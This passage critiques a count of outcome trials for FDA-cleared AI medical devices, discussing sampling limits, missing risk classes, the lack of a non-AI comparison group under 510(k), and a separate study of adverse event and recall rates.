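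Two well-known trials are not enough to estimate how many others the search missed. Researchers could get a better estimate by picking 100 of the unlinked devices at random and searching thoroughly for trials of each, including trials that began after authorization. If they found no outcome trials, the share of unlinked devices with such a trial would very likely be below 3 percent, or about 40 devices.

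The count also can't show whether the riskiest devices have the best evidence. The researchers did not systematically record each device's risk class or how closely doctors supervise its use, so a program that cleans up images counts the same as one that guides treatment.

The count also doesn't show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other devices, because the study had no comparison group of products without AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this, but they compare AI devices mainly with new drugs and high-risk devices, which face stricter rules. A fairer comparison would be with other products that the FDA cleared through 510(k). If outcome trials are just as rare for those, the 510(k) standard is a more likely cause than anything particular to AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues reply that the gap is urgent either way, because AI devices are numerous and arriving quickly.

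Lin and colleagues compare AI devices with other 510(k) products on safety reports, not trials. They found adverse event reports for 5.2 percent of AI devices and recalls for 5.8 percent, lower rates than earlier studies found for products such as implants. The comparison may understate the harm from AI devices, because a hospital can easily report a broken implant but may never learn that software contributed to a missed diagnosis.
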